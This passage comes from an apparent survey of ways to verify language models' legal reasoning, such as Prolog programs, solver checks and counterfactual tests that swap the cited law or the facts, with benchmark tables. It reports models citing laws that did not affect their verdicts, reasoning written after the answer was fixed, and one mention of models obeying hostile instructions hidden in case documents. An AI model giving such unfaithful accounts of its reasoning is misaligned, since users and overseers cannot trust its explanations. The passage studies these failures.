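When the delivery date is missing, an unsupported conclusion can pass the check even if the model translates the clause correctly. The model could assume that tenants post their notices in good time and add Delivered ≤ −5, which means that the letter arrived by 26 May. The "ungrounded" label is therefore dependable only to the extent that the model avoids inventing premises. Someone reviewing a passed chain should read the common-sense premises first and ask for a source for any that decides a legal question.

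### Letting a program compute the answer

In VeriCoT, the model reaches an answer in ordinary prose and the solver checks it afterwards. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had the model write a program in Prolog, the language for logical rules, and let the program compute the answer. For the lease, the main rule could be:

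```
valid(Letter) :- written(Letter), delivered(Letter, D),
                 leaves(L), L - D >= 30.
```

With the dates added as facts, the program subtracts 1 from 25, compares 24 with 30 and reports that the notice was not valid. The answer can't contradict the program's rules and facts. The program also records how the system got its answer, which a written chain of thought may not do. This design therefore largely avoids unfaithful reasoning, as long as the system reports the program's output unchanged. Jurayj and colleagues give this as a main reason for using the design, because a taxpayer or auditor can inspect the program and find any mistakes.

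The design has no direct equivalent of "ungrounded". Like the coverage program in *ATA*, Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so a missing delivery date will usually give the same result as a late letter. (If the program never defines delivery dates at all, it may stop with an error.)

Jurayj and colleagues tested three methods on the 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount of tax. In the first, the model received the statutes and answered directly. In the second, it translated the relevant rules and the facts into Prolog. In the third, people had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples. An answer had to match the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

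Each cell gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Model translates rules and facts | People translate rules, model translates facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
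| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

When the models translated everything into programs themselves, o3 gained 19 right answers but GPT-5 lost 23, mostly because a third of its programs gave no answer. When its programs did give an answer, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5 without a program. A program can also run but be a bad translation, as with DeepSeek-V3, where 43 of the 54 programs that gave an answer were wrong.

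Hand-translated statutes helped most models a great deal, which suggests that the rules were harder to translate than the facts. Similarly, Dou and colleagues found that Prolog programs often failed because the model had used the wrong rule. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, gaining only two right answers. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that models trained for long reasoning are worse at copying the format of worked examples.

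In another test, an answer was accepted only when two attempts agreed. GPT-4.1's direct answer matched the answer from its program, which used hand-translated statutes, in 47 of 100 cases, and all 47 were right. The other 53 would go to a human expert. With only 47 accepted answers, their true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

To compare errors with missing answers, the researchers estimated what each system would cost a company that had to pay for the system's mistakes. They counted $270 for each case passed to an expert, the full amount of any overpayment, and a 20% penalty on large underpayments. GPT-5 cost $299 per case when answering directly and $15.78 with hand-translated statutes. (The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to a system that requires two matching answers, but its results table lists that system at $29.28.) Small underpayments cost nothing under this formula,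 so the estimate isn't a pure measure of accuracy.

### Newer models and altered tax rules

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and also included the questions about whether a provision applies. Their Prolog method used the hand-translated statutes. These are the accuracy figures for four of the twelve models:

| Model | Does the provision apply? Direct | Same questions: Prolog | How much tax? Direct | Same questions: Prolog |
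|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 85.7% | 72.9% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 82.3% |

Using Prolog made all twelve models more accurate at calculating tax but worse at deciding whether a provision applied. Most contract and statute review is closer to deciding whether a provision applies. Prolog is most useful when a legal question involves a long calculation.

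The direct scores may be too high, because SARA has been public since 2020 and models may have memorised it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for memorisation by asking models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from close paraphrases. After an adjustment for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve numbers, GPT-5's accuracy when it answered directly fell from 98% to 73% when both had changed, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95%. They conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the direct scores.

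Memorisation is a plausible cause, but the test also favoured Prolog. The researchers computed the new answers with the same hand-translated statutes that the Prolog method used, so any mismatch between the program and the text would lower only the direct answers' scores. When both the cases and the rules were changed, the false statements were also within about 5% of the correct tax, which may make them harder to reject than the originals. When only the cases or only the rules were changed, nine strong models all scored between 83% and 86%. Such similar scores could mean that part of the answer key doesn't match the altered text.

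### Later systems and the translation problem

VERGE, the system by Singh and colleagues, is the closest successor to VeriCoT and shares several of its authors. To catch mistranslations, it tries writing three formulas for each logical claim and accepts a translation only if at least two of the three are logically equivalent. It sends vague and common-sense claims to a panel of model judges instead of Z3. A claim that the judges support scores 0.9, which is higher than the score for a claim that Z3 finds only possible, so an invented legal rule could still score well if the system classed it as common sense.

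Singh and colleagues tested VERGE on logic benchmarks and law-school admission puzzles, but not on statutes or contracts. With GPT-OSS-120B, VERGE solved 91.7% of the admission puzzles, compared with 87.8% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These puzzles include all their rules, so they don't test whether a system can translate a badly drafted clause into logic or notice that a case file is missing a fact.

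*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, a system that does work with statutes. Models acting as prosecutor and defence propose facts and provisions, and Z3 tests the conditions and exceptions of each provision. The system then uses priority rules to choose among the provisions that fit, for example by preferring a specific provision to a general one. This could help with the special-rule errors described earlier. However, the system keeps revising until its formula is satisfiable, meaning that the facts and the provision can be true together. Satisfiability is weaker than entailment unless the system treats every unproved condition as unmet.

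All these designs depend on the initial translation into logic. Wang and colleagues found that models translating contract clauses added rules the text didn't contain, and statutes cause similar problems. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a test that needs no answer key. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

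They tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. Without repairs, only 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules produced equivalent formulas, depending on the model and the code. With the best repair method, in which Claude Opus 4.6 located the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, the figures reached 90.7% and 94.7%. Some exceptions still failed because the English version restated them as positive rules, and the second formula then reversed their meaning.

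Equivalent formulas can still share an error. In about 16% of the rules with equivalent formulas, a small language model flagged the English version as different in meaning from the original, although that model is unreliable on legal text. In the lease, for example, if the first translation leaves out "only", the English version and the second formula will leave it out too. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot catch such omissions, so a person still has to compare the first formula with the original clause.

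## Testing whether the verdict depends on the cited law

A solver can show that a conclusion follows from the written premises, but not that the model used those premises to reach it. To detect unfaithful reasoning, a tester changes something the model cites as a reason, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes.

In the invented lease, a model might cite the 30-day period, count 24 days and answer "invalid". The tester could shorten the period in the lease to 20 days and run the model again. The right answer would then be "valid". If the model still outputs "invalid", it either didn't use the new period or misapplied it. The tester should also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the tenant's name. If that edit also changes the answer, the model may simply be unstable.

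### Earlier tests, outside law

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that something in a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example from everyday morality. A model answered "yes" to a question when the prompt left out the user's opinion and "no" when the prompt included it, but its reasoning never mentioned that opinion.

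*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls this error an omission. The opposite error is false attribution, in which a model credits a source that had no influence on its answer, such as a cited law that made no difference to the verdict.

Leaving out a real influence is more debatable as a sign of unfaithfulness than claiming a false one. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain can omit a hint that influenced the answer because any short account of a long computation must be incomplete. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. But incompleteness doesn't explain why a model would claim to have relied on a law it didn't use.

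*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* edited the reasoning instead of the prompt. In one algebra problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using its written steps.

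The researchers also cut chains of reasoning short and asked for an answer at that point. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. Because the effect varies so much between tasks, results from science or algebra can't show how much models rely on their reasoning in law.

### Replacing the law in four datasets

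Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on the cited law. They kept the text of each case the same, replaced the legal authority, and compared the two verdicts. They used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 30 cases per comparison.

| Dataset | Question | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Do the facts violate Article 8 (private and family life)? | Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) |
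| US Supreme Court | Is the case about criminal procedure? | Economic activity |
| ContractNLI | Does the agreement include a duty to give notice of compelled disclosure? | A duty not to solicit |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five holdings did the court attribute to the precedent it cited? | The precedent's name becomes "Doe v. Roe" |

The word "authority" fits the Supreme Court set only loosely, as Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, because a subject area isn't a law that a court can apply.

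The same verdict can be correct under two different laws. If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model should answer "no violation" under both. The most useful results therefore come from cases where the correct verdicts differ, because a model that always answered correctly would change its verdict in every one.

| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
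| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Legal-Δ-14B | – | – | 66.7% |

The models failed to change their verdicts in a third to nearly four-fifths of these cases. The ContractNLI figures are very rough because they cover only 10 to 12 agreements per model. For example, 8 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

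An unchanged verdict in these cases means one of the two answers was wrong, but it doesn't show why. The model may have ignored the law, or it may have considered both laws and misapplied one. Ordinary mistakes could explain the ContractNLI results. Qwen3-8B was 76.7% accurate on that dataset. If its errors on the two versions of a question were independent, it would get both right 59% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time, so its verdict would change in about 64% of cases, which is close to the observed 66.7%.

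On the other two datasets, the same calculation predicts more changes than were observed for all five models. For Qwen3-8B, it predicts 80% on human rights and 72% on the Supreme Court, but the observed rates were 48.1% and 33.3%. The models seem to have tended to give the same verdict for the same facts, whichever law the question named. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from the ordinary samples, and the cases with differing answers may be harder.

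### The headline comparison

The paper's abstract contrasts two other figures. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but across all sampled cases their verdicts changed much less often:

- 0.0% to 21.7% of the time on CaseHOLD.
- 30.0% to 76.7% on the human rights and Supreme Court sets.
- 43.3% to 50.0% on ContractNLI.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect model would not change its verdict every time. On ContractNLI, the correct answers differed for only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would name the right duty in 100% of its outputs but change its verdict in only 40% of cases. The tested models changed theirs slightly too often. Qwen3-8B changed 8 of the 12 verdicts it should have changed and 5 of the 18 it should have kept, for a total of 13.

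The naming rate also means little by itself. The prompt told the models to name the authority they relied on, and except on CaseHOLD the question had already named it, so a model could score 100% by copying the name from the question. The study doesn't show how often models cite a law without being asked. It does support the conclusion that readers can infer almost nothing from a citation about whether the law affected the verdict, since the models named the law nearly every time, even when their verdicts didn't depend on it.

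Neither size nor legal training clearly solved the problem. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate of change on the Supreme Court set (76.7%) but only 40.0% on human rights, within the range of the smaller models. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, did no better than the general models overall, though Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from partial files. Most differences between individual models were too small to distinguish from chance. Sadhu and colleagues also report a separate weakness: the models often obeyed hostile instructions hidden in case documents.

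### Changing a name without changing the law

The CaseHOLD results need to be interpreted differently because the researchers replaced only the precedent's name and kept the surrounding text and the five candidate holdings the same. If the text already makes clear which holding fits, the right answer is the same for "Doe v. Roe" as for the real case, and keeping the same answer is not an error.

In the lease, the equivalent edit would change the clause's number from 12 to 14 and keep its wording, so the notice would still be six days late. Qwen3-8B changed none of its 18 usable answers on CaseHOLD, which could be the best result in the study rather than the worst. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant and treat the other three datasets as better evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

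### How much change comes from the wording

Models sometimes change their answers when nothing important has changed. To estimate how often, the researchers reworded the human rights question while keeping its meaning, the article and the facts. In a separate test, they replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. These are the rates of changed verdicts:

| Model | Question reworded | Placeholder | Article 3 for Article 8 |
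|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% |

For every model, replacing the article changed more verdicts than rewording did, so the article had some effect. But the rewording rates are 36% to 46% as high as the replacement rates, so a substantial share of the changes that look like sensitivity to the law might have happened anyway. The rewording test covered only this pair of articles, so the Supreme Court and ContractNLI results can't be corrected in the same way.

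The placeholder results are harder to interpret. For both Qwen models, a meaningless article changed more verdicts than a real one, which Sadhu and colleagues treat as an unresolved problem for their method. The explanation may be harmless. No one can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a model that noticed the placeholder was meaningless should switch from "violation" to "no violation" in many cases. Half of the sampled cases did violate Article 8, so one would expect such a model to change roughly 50% of its verdicts.

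### When the verdict becomes fixed

The researchers also tried to find where in each chain the model's verdict became fixed. At each position in the text, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict what comes next. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of each sentence and applied the model's final prediction step to it. For the Supreme Court and ContractNLI questions, this gave the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

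The human rights verdicts were several tokens long, so for these the researchers counted how many of the 200 most likely next tokens were associated with each verdict. They corrected the counts for words that are common whatever the verdict. On every dataset, they treated a sentence as undecided unless one verdict scored at least 1.5 times as high as the next highest.

The verdict counts as fixed from the earliest sentence after which the reading never changes. If the readings for a five-sentence lease chain are undecided, valid, invalid, invalid and invalid, the verdict became fixed at the third sentence. The position depends on the method, since removing the word-count correction moved it in 8 of 30 human rights cases for Qwen3-8B.

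Sadhu and colleagues found no case in which the verdict became fixed before the reasoning first named the law. The design made almost any other result impossible, so this is weak evidence that the law came before the verdict. The models usually named the law in their opening sentence, and the researchers took their first reading at the end of that sentence. A verdict that was fixed before the model wrote anything would still have registered as fixed only after the naming. The researchers acknowledge that their 0% could be an artefact of this kind. A reading taken just before the first sentence would help to show whether it is.

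A larger study of general reasoning, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models often settle on an answer early. The researchers tested nine open-weight models on seven problem sets in subjects such as mathematics, logic and planning. After each step, they checked whether the hidden state gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and whether the written text had reached that answer yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the hidden-state signal had already stabilised while the model went on writing.

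Replacing much of that later text left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The researchers also removed the signal for the answer from the hidden states, which changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for one model on one task. The signal therefore had some causal role, although the 55% figure is the largest effect from several settings.

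These results are compatible with the 0% in the legal study, because an answer can become fixed after the first sentence but long before the last. A model whose answer is fixed early may still have applied the law, since it could compare 24 days with 30 as it reads the question and then write out the comparison. Legal writing may also lower the agreement score for a harmless reason, since the *Gutachtenstil* puts the result last even if the writer has known it from the start. The 61.9% is a poor guide to the rate in law because the figure varied by task, from 4.4% to 91.6% for particular combinations of model and problem set.

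### Changing which law governs

A test in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties because changing the law reverses the expected answer. It reused an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had decided a dispute over a car accident. The injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials described it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The task was to decide which state's law applied.

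The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, assumed in the experiment to be the state where both people lived. Moving the same case from a Wyoming court to a South Dakota court therefore reverses the expected answer.

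GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, 25 on each of eight versions of the case. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the judges scored 52%. Older models ranged from 50% to 92%. These results suggest that stronger models may not share the failures that *Cited but Not Consulted* found in small open-weight models, at least when the materials set out the competing rules and arguments in full. But all the versions came from a single dispute, and 25 runs on the same version are weaker evidence than runs on 25 different cases.

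GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which made it right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its verdict depended on the facts, not on the governing law. If the researchers had used only South Dakota courts and varied the facts, GPT-4.1 would have scored 100%.

Posner and Saran question one part of the answer key. They think South Dakota's standard allows other answers, so a judge who reached a different one did not necessarily make a mistake. The Wyoming rule is clearer, so GPT-4.1's failure there is harder to defend.

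The experiment also varied whether the passenger or the driver seemed more sympathetic, which should not have mattered. This had no significant effect on any of the models. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) had used a similar design for a war crimes appeal. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported doing so, and significantly less often when precedent supported reversing it. Whether the defendant was sympathetic had no significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions, but it did influence the human judges who took the same test.

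### Changing the facts

Other tests keep the law the same but change a fact that the law makes decisive. Jambula's *FACET* (2026) alters the facts of US tort cases (claims for wrongful harm) and checks whether the model changes its account of which factors mattered. According to Sadhu and colleagues' summary, models updated their accounts for moderately well-established factors but not for the most standard ones. Perhaps models have learned to mention the standard factors regardless of the facts.

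For *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 cases. The study measured how often the model's cited article, charge or sentence changed as the law required. The rate was 43% for the original model, 61% after ordinary training on examples and 83% after training with the study's own method.

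The 83% in *JPO* shows only that the output responds to the facts, though the paper presents it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. A model could go straight from the facts to the predicted sentence and write reasoning to match. Testing the reasoning would require editing the chain, as the researchers did with the television problem.

Fact tests can also mislead if they count only one kind of error. A model that starts to convict less often will make fewer false findings of guilt, even if its verdicts depend no more on the evidence than before. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 11,478 matched pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, and the other case changes one decisive condition so that the charge is no longer established. A model has to get both cases right to show that it can distinguish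 them.

They also wrote shortened case descriptions, only some of which kept enough evidence to support the charge. This helps identify models that assume any short description lacks enough evidence. A tester could do the same with the lease by removing the rent and the address from one copy and the delivery date from another. Only removing the delivery date should stop the model from reaching a verdict.

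### Verdicts that depend on the law without following from it

A model can reason badly even if its verdict always changes with the law. The model in the earlier example, which applies "at least 30 days" as "at most 30 days", could make the same mistake when the tester shortens the period to 20 days. The tenant gives 24 days' notice in both versions.

| Period in the lease | Right answer | Model's answer |
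|---|---|---|
| At least 30 days | Invalid | Valid |
| At least 20 days | Valid | Invalid |

The verdict depends entirely on the clause but contradicts it both times. A test that counts only changes in the verdict would give this model a perfect score. Checking whether each verdict is correct as well would reveal the mistake.

Checking only whether a model's verdicts are correct can miss an unsupported conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues illustrate their method with prison staff who read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model answers "violation" under Article 8 and "no violation" under Article 3. Suppose both answers are right, but the model's only argument under Article 8 is that medical letters are private and the article protects private life. The verdict changed with the law, as it should have. But Article 8 permits interference with private life that is lawful and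 necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. The argument doesn't address whether that exception applies, so its premises don't establish a violation. A reader has to compare the argument with each condition in the article to notice the gap.
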